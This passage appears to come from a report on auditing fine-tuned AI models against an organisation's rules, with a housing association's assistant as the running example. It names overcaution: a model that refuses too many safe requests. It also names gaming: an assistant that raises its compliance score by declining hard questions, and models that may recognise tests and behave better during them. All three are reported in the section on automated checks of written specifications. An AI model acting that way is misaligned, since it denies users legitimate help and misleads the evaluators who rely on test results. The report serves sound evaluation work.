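Even if 30 test answers contain no forbidden predictions, the assistant could still be making them in nearly one answer in ten. A single failure among the 30 would raise that upper bound to about 15%. Small samples reveal large failures much more reliably than small ones, and 30 cases were enough to show the problem with caseworkers.

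The association has four combinations of rule and user group to test: brevity for tenants, detail for caseworkers, and the ban on predictions for both. Thirty cases for each make 120 judgements. The association may want 300 cases for the ban with each group, because that is its most important rule, which would bring the total to 660. At two minutes each, those judgements take 22 hours of staff time, or 44 if two officers judge every answer.

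A long rulebook takes much more time to test. IBM's conduct guide contains 306 policies, and testing each with 30 cases would need 9,180 judgements, or 306 hours at 30 judgements an hour. Requiring a perfect score would also be too strict. A model that breaks every policy just 1% of the time has a 26% chance of failing at least one of a policy's 30 cases, so about 80 of the 306 policies would show a failure. The client has to decide beforehand how many failures it will accept under each policy.

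These calculations assume that the cases are independent and resemble real questions. Thirty rewordings of one complaint about damp provide little more evidence than a single case.

### When a model grades the answers

Few organisations can spare 306 hours, so many will want a judge model to grade each answer against the client's rubric. Before relying on the model's grades, the client has to compare them with grades from its own staff.

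The officers could grade 200 answers without seeing the judge's verdicts, compare their grades with the judge's for each rule, correct the judge's instructions, and repeat the comparison on new answers. They need to know the share of violations the judge caught and the share of acceptable answers it wrongly flagged, because here too overall agreement can hide missed violations. Suppose 10 of the 200 answers contain a forbidden prediction, and the judge catches the two that say "you will win" but misses the eight that say "complaints like yours usually fail". If it grades everything else correctly, it agrees with the officers on 96% of answers while missing 80% of the violations.

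*LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (2026) reports a small comparison of this kind, in which a model checked 11 loan applications against 36 of a lender's rules, for a total of 396 checks. It correctly marked 11 of the 13 known policy exceptions. One miss involved absent covenants, and in the other the model identified the exception but marked the rule as satisfied because the application had disclosed it. The model also found exceptions that people had overlooked, such as missing collateral, and raised some false alarms. The lender's own records revealed the misses, but 13 exceptions are too few to measure the checker well, since 11 out of 13 is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 55% to 98%.

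That uncertainty carries over to any failure rate the judge reports. If s is the share of real failures the judge catches and f is the share of good answers it wrongly flags, then

actual failure rate = (share flagged − f) / (s − f)

Suppose a judge flags 8% of the assistant's answers and f is 3%. If s is 85%, the actual failure rate is 6.1%. If s could be anything from 55% to 98%, the actual rate could range from 9.6% down to 5.3%. The correction also works only if the officers checked the judge on answers like the ones it now grades.

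Changing the judge can change the result considerably. Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, used one model to judge how well others followed written rules, then rescored the same stored answers with two judges from other companies. The ranking of the models stayed the same, but one model's score varied by as much as 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. So the association may be able to use a judge to determine which of two versions is better, but not whether either meets a 95% threshold.

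A judge can also follow the wording of a rule too closely. In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) had models judge answers against OpenAI's Model Spec. One of its statements told the assistant to help prevent imminent harm, but with a disclaimer and only generic advice. The judges marked answers as violations for explaining how to perform CPR, which could save a life. Ahmed and colleagues blame both the judges' narrow reading and the wording of the statement. A judge given the vendor's 80-word limit would make the same mistake. The officers' labels would reveal the problem, but if the same wording had already shaped the training data, rewriting the judge's prompt would only hide it.

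### Automated checks of a written specification

Software can also generate the test questions. Ahmed and colleagues split three developers' public specifications into 118 statements. For each one, a model generated situations in which the statement would matter and turned them into prompts. A judge rated how well each prompt tested the statement, and the researchers chose 20 prompts per statement from across the range of ratings. They also checked a small sample by hand. Sixteen models answered the resulting 2,360 prompts, and judge models decided whether each answer complied.

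When each developer's own model served as the judge, Anthropic's models complied with their specification in 82% of cases, OpenAI's in 76% and Google's in 64%. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Averaging the verdicts of judges from all three companies changed the scores little. This makes it less likely that the judges favoured their own company's models, but they could still all misread a specification in the same way.

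Rhodes and Singer designed their check to accept any organisation's rulebook. They extracted 1,003 obligations from 11 documents, including financial regulations and AI developers' specifications. Three models then decided which obligations an AI assistant could obey or break in a single response, and fewer than half qualified. Each remaining rule that they could safely test got four questions: a direct request, a realistic scenario, a borderline case and one that pressed the model to break the rule. The overall score is

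score = 1 − Σ wᵢvᵢ / Σ wᵢ

where vᵢ is the average violation of rule i, from 0 to 1, and wᵢ is 5 for a strict rule and 1.5 for a softer one. If the assistant always broke the ban on predictions and always followed two softer rules on length and detail, it would score 1 − 5/8 = 0.375.

A client that uses such a tool should read the list of rules that the tool left out. When a human expert reviewed a sample, the expert agreed with 94.4% of the rules the models had kept from developers' specifications, but with only half of those from analytical reports. Four questions are also too few to test any one rule well, since four answers without a violation still leave a 95% upper bound of 52.7% on the rate at which the model breaks the rule. The score also ignores questions that the model declines to answer, so an assistant could raise its score by refusing the hard ones. Rhodes and Singer propose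 a separate measure for refusals. The association would need one, since annotators' safety labels made one of OpenAI's models refuse too many safe requests.

Two checks of the same model can give very different figures. Rhodes and Singer report that GPT-4o, a 2024 model, failed 70.7% of the strict rules that applied to it in OpenAI's Model Spec. *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* split the Model Spec into 197 testable rules, tested models in long adversarial conversations, and found a violation rate of 11.7% for GPT-4o. Rhodes and Singer counted only the strict rules and left out many of those on prohibited content, which models tend to follow best. A supplier could truthfully quote either kind of figure, so the association should agree on a method before it sets a threshold.

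The same audit found much lower violation rates in newer models. On Anthropic's constitution, the rate fell from 15.0% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 2.0% for Sonnet 4.6. This is good evidence that developers can train a model to follow a long document they wrote themselves. But the researchers could not rule out that newer models recognise tests and behave better during them. This is another reason for the association to test with real enquiries.

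Most of these checks test one rule at a time, though a single question can involve several. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Policy*, created 30 fictional organisations and wrote requests that required a chatbot to apply several policies in one answer. They specified what each answer should provide and avoid. Nine models made errors on 33.1% of the requests. In the housing project, a caseworker might ask for the full history of a dispute and how similar ones ended. The assistant should give the history and decline to predict the outcome. Testing each rule separately would not show whether it can do both.

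### Comparing the reasons behind decisions

A model can reach the right decision for the wrong reasons, and then go wrong on unusual cases. Weller and Barkett (2026), in *Whose Alignment?*, propose a method called CALM (Contextualized Alignment Lens Model) to detect this. It needs a set of past decisions and a list of cues, the facts that might have influenced them. A logistic regression estimates how strongly each cue pushed the organisation towards one decision or the other. The model then decides the same cases, and a second regression estimates its weights. The two lists of weights, β_org and β_model, give a cosine similarity:

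cos θ = (β_org · β_model) / (‖β_org‖ ‖β_model‖)

The result is 1 if the weights have the same proportions, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. Weller and Barkett tried this on rulings by the European Court of Human Rights about the right to a fair trial, and on a German credit dataset that they treat as a lender's past decisions.

| | Court rulings | Credit decisions |
|---|---|---|
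| Cases compared | 1,000 | 600 |
| Cues | 45 | 20 |
| Models | 10 | 5 |
| Similarity without guidance | −0.21 to 0.84 | −0.25 to 0.06 |
| After telling models the organisation's weights | Rose for 8 models, significantly for 3 | Rose for all 5, but never above 0.21 |
| Correlation between similarity and accuracy | 0.85 | 0.77, or 0.36 without one model |

For the court, similarity and accuracy mostly rose together, so a simple accuracy test would have identified many of the same poor models. CALM also showed what to correct. After the researchers described the court's weights to Claude Haiku 4.5, its similarity rose from −0.06 to 0.63.

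The credit results show more clearly why accuracy is not enough. DeepSeek-v3.2 approved 5.5% of applicants and GPT-5.4-mini approved 68%, yet their accuracy was similar, at 52.5% and 48.3%. They would be very different lenders, although counting approvals is enough to show that. All five models performed near chance, while a regression on the same cues reached 71.5% accuracy, so the task may have been too hard for the models.

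Past decisions are a risky standard because they may contain practices the client now rejects. In the credit data, personal status and sex had a weight of 0.16, about the same as length of employment, and being a foreign worker had a weight of 0.13. When the researchers told the models about the old weights, the models relied more on legitimate cues such as loan length, but four of the five relied less on whether the applicant was a foreign worker. Weller and Barkett cannot say whether the models were resisting discrimination or were just bad at adopting the policy.

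Suppose the association also wants its assistant to suggest which repairs are urgent. A regression on the officers' past decisions gives a weight of 2 for a home without heating, 1 for a young child and −1 for a tenant in arrears. A model that copies these weights has a cosine similarity score of 1. A model with weights of 2, 1 and 0, which ignores arrears, scores 5 / (√6 × √5) = 0.91. If the association has since decided that tenants in arrears shouldn't wait longer for repairs, it wants the model with the lower score. The officers should therefore read the old weights and correct them before using them as a target.

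CALM also accounts for only the cues that someone has listed, and it treats their effects as additive. It suits repeated yes-or-no decisions, so it wouldn't help much with the association's rules on length and wording.

### Reading the rules back from the labels

The client can also ask what rules its training data appears to teach. *Inverse Constitutional AI* treats this as a compression problem. It looks for a list c of at most n principles that maximises

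agreement(p, p_M(c))

where p is the set of recorded choices and p_M(c) is the set of choices a language model M makes when it follows the list. The method has five steps:

1. A language model looks at each preference pair and proposes principles that would explain the choice.
2. The software groups similar principles.
3. It keeps one from each group.
4. A model applies each remaining principle to the pairs, and the software counts how often this reproduces the recorded choice.
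5. The software keeps the principles that help most and drops those that rarely apply.

The officers would then accept or reject each principle. They would accept "choose the shorter answer to a tenant" and immediately reject "choose the answer that tells the tenant how such complaints usually end".

Unlike the other methods here, this one has passed tests with planted rules. The researchers built small datasets, each from three known rules, such as preferring lemon to raspberry ice cream, and the recovered lists often closely matched the rules. They also reversed the human labels in a public dataset. GPT-4o agreed with the reversed labels 27% of the time without a list, and 66% of the time with a list recovered from 65 pairs. This is encouraging for a client, because a vendor's misreading may also contradict a model's default judgments. But the older GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance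 with the same lists, so the method's success depends on which model uses the list.

The researchers warn that a principle can fit the data even if no annotator had it in mind. For example, a preference for overly long responses matched about 57% of choices in two public datasets. The annotators' intent hardly matters to the association, because a model trained on the labels can learn the pattern either way.

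A bigger problem is that a list of principles does not settle conflicts between them. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) applied the same lists in two ways. In one, a language model read the whole list and chose a response. In the other, a model applied each principle separately to cast a vote. The two methods agreed only 73% of the time. Different models applying the same principle also agreed on 73% of votes, compared with 81% when the model stayed the same. Rewriting weak principles using counterexamples raised the first figure to 78%. Even then, the lists reproduced only about 65% of new choices, where guessing would give 50%. Officers should therefore see several labelled pairs beside each principle, including pairs where two principles conflict.

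*Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment* (2025) improved the method but still reports difficulty recovering principles from datasets where responses differ very subtly. To an outsider, "complaints like yours usually fail" may differ only subtly from an ordinary explanation of the procedure. The audit method from *What's In My Human Feedback?* would give the officers a second list to compare.

The same technique could describe the finished model. The association would pair answers from the starting model with answers from the trained one, mark the trained model's answers as the chosen ones, and ask for principles that explain the difference. If the list included "mentions how similar cases ended", the officers would know to investigate that behavior.

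### When the intermediary writes the test

All these tests have the same weakness if the supplier controls them. A consultancy that thinks only statements like "you will win" count as predictions will use that definition in the guidelines, the rubric and the test. The assistant could then answer 300 questions about disputes, say "usually fail" in 120 of them, and pass every time. The 1% upper bound would be correct for the consultancy's rule but not for the client's.

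An independent tester won't necessarily discover that a model departs from the client's values. *How to train an LLM to follow a code of conduct* describes how the developer of the Jamba models turned the AI principles of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, into 60 statements. A separate company, Haize Labs, then tested the models against those statements. An independent tester can find answers that break a statement, but it won't find a statement that misrepresents the original principle unless someone asks it to compare the two.

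*Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) used a better arrangement in a project on rules for workplace AI systems. Security engineers wrote the reference policies, and the researchers scored the models' versions against them. The engineers also reviewed the results before using them.

Suppliers can reasonably reply that they, unlike housing officers, know how models go wrong. An officer may think only of polite, simple questions. Simulations by Lee and Kahng support this to some extent. When they asked a model for typical user comments, only 3% of the comments exposed a mistake, compared with 64% when the model looked for cases that the instructions left unclear.

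So it makes sense for the supplier or its software to suggest many of the questions, but the officers must judge the answers and add hidden questions of their own. They don't need to judge every answer. If 40% of the answers contain "usually fail", the chance that 30 randomly chosen ones contain none is about one in five million. If only 1% do, the chance is 74%, so the officers should also search the answers for wording that worries them.

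Client-written tests can be flawed too. If nobody at the association has noticed that its rules conflict when a caseworker asks about past outcomes, its hidden questions probably won't cover that case. A supplier that spots the gap should be able to propose a question, as long as the association decides the right answer.

### Why results often lead to no fix

Even a good test may not lead to a better model. In the interviews for *Results-Actionability Gap*, 17 of 19 practitioners had trouble turning evaluation results into improvements. They mostly worked with prompts, and a client with a fine-tuned model has even more possible causes of a poor result to consider.

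Some results were too vague to act on. One tester found a team's chatbot patronising, which the team had not noticed, but the team could not tell from this whether to change the tone, length or order of the conversation. Other results were precise but had no obvious cause, because a low score could come from the instructions, the retrieved documents, the model or a combination.

Some teams had not decided how they would respond to a bad result. One practitioner asked colleagues, "If we get a groundedness score of 0.5, what do we do?" (Groundedness is how well the source documents support an answer.) The best reply was that they would monitor trends, and nobody would say whether a bad score would lead them to withdraw the product. Another practitioner described teams releasing products with known faults because the findings had arrived too late. The association can avoid some of these problems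 by agreeing in the contract on what happens after a bad result, and by testing an early version.

It can also trace each failure back through the training data. The officers, or someone working for them, would look up the training pairs most like the failed case:

| What they find | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The labels favour the same mistake | Misread guidelines | Rewrite the rule and relabel the pairs |
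| The labels are right, but there are very few such pairs | A gap in the data | Collect more examples |
| Only caseworkers' questions fail, and the data does not show who asked | Missing context | Add the type of user and retrain |
| The officers accept the answer, but the judge model does not | A faulty judge | Correct the judge and leave the assistant alone |

Lee and Kahng built a tool that uses failures to revise the instructions and expand the test set together. The tool suggests difficult inputs, and the user marks any wrong response and explains what is wrong with it. The tool then generates three similar inputs to check whether the explanation holds more widely, proposes a change to the instructions, and runs the new version on every case collected so far. A model provisionally judges the responses, using the user's earlier labels as examples, and the user can overrule it.

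With this tool, the 16 students collected an average of 14 test cases instead of 8, and the F1 score on the held-out comments was 0.69 instead of 0.56. In simulations with fixed policies, one round of changes raised accuracy from 0.40 to 0.50, or to 0.43 without the explanations and similar cases. Accuracy levelled off at about 0.59 over repeated rounds, so most of the gain came early and many errors remained.

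The tool changes instructions in seconds, but relabelling and retraining can take weeks. The association could still collect cases and reasons in the same way and pass them to the consultancy in batches, perhaps after each trial model. One practitioner whom Lee and Kahng interviewed could arrange human review only about once a month, which might be often enough for that schedule.

The growing set cannot replace the hidden one. Once the officers have shown the consultancy a failed case, the next model may pass it because someone trained on that case or a similar one. Lee and Kahng measured the students' results on comments that had not been used to write the instructions, and the association will likewise need new questions for every round that counts towards acceptance.
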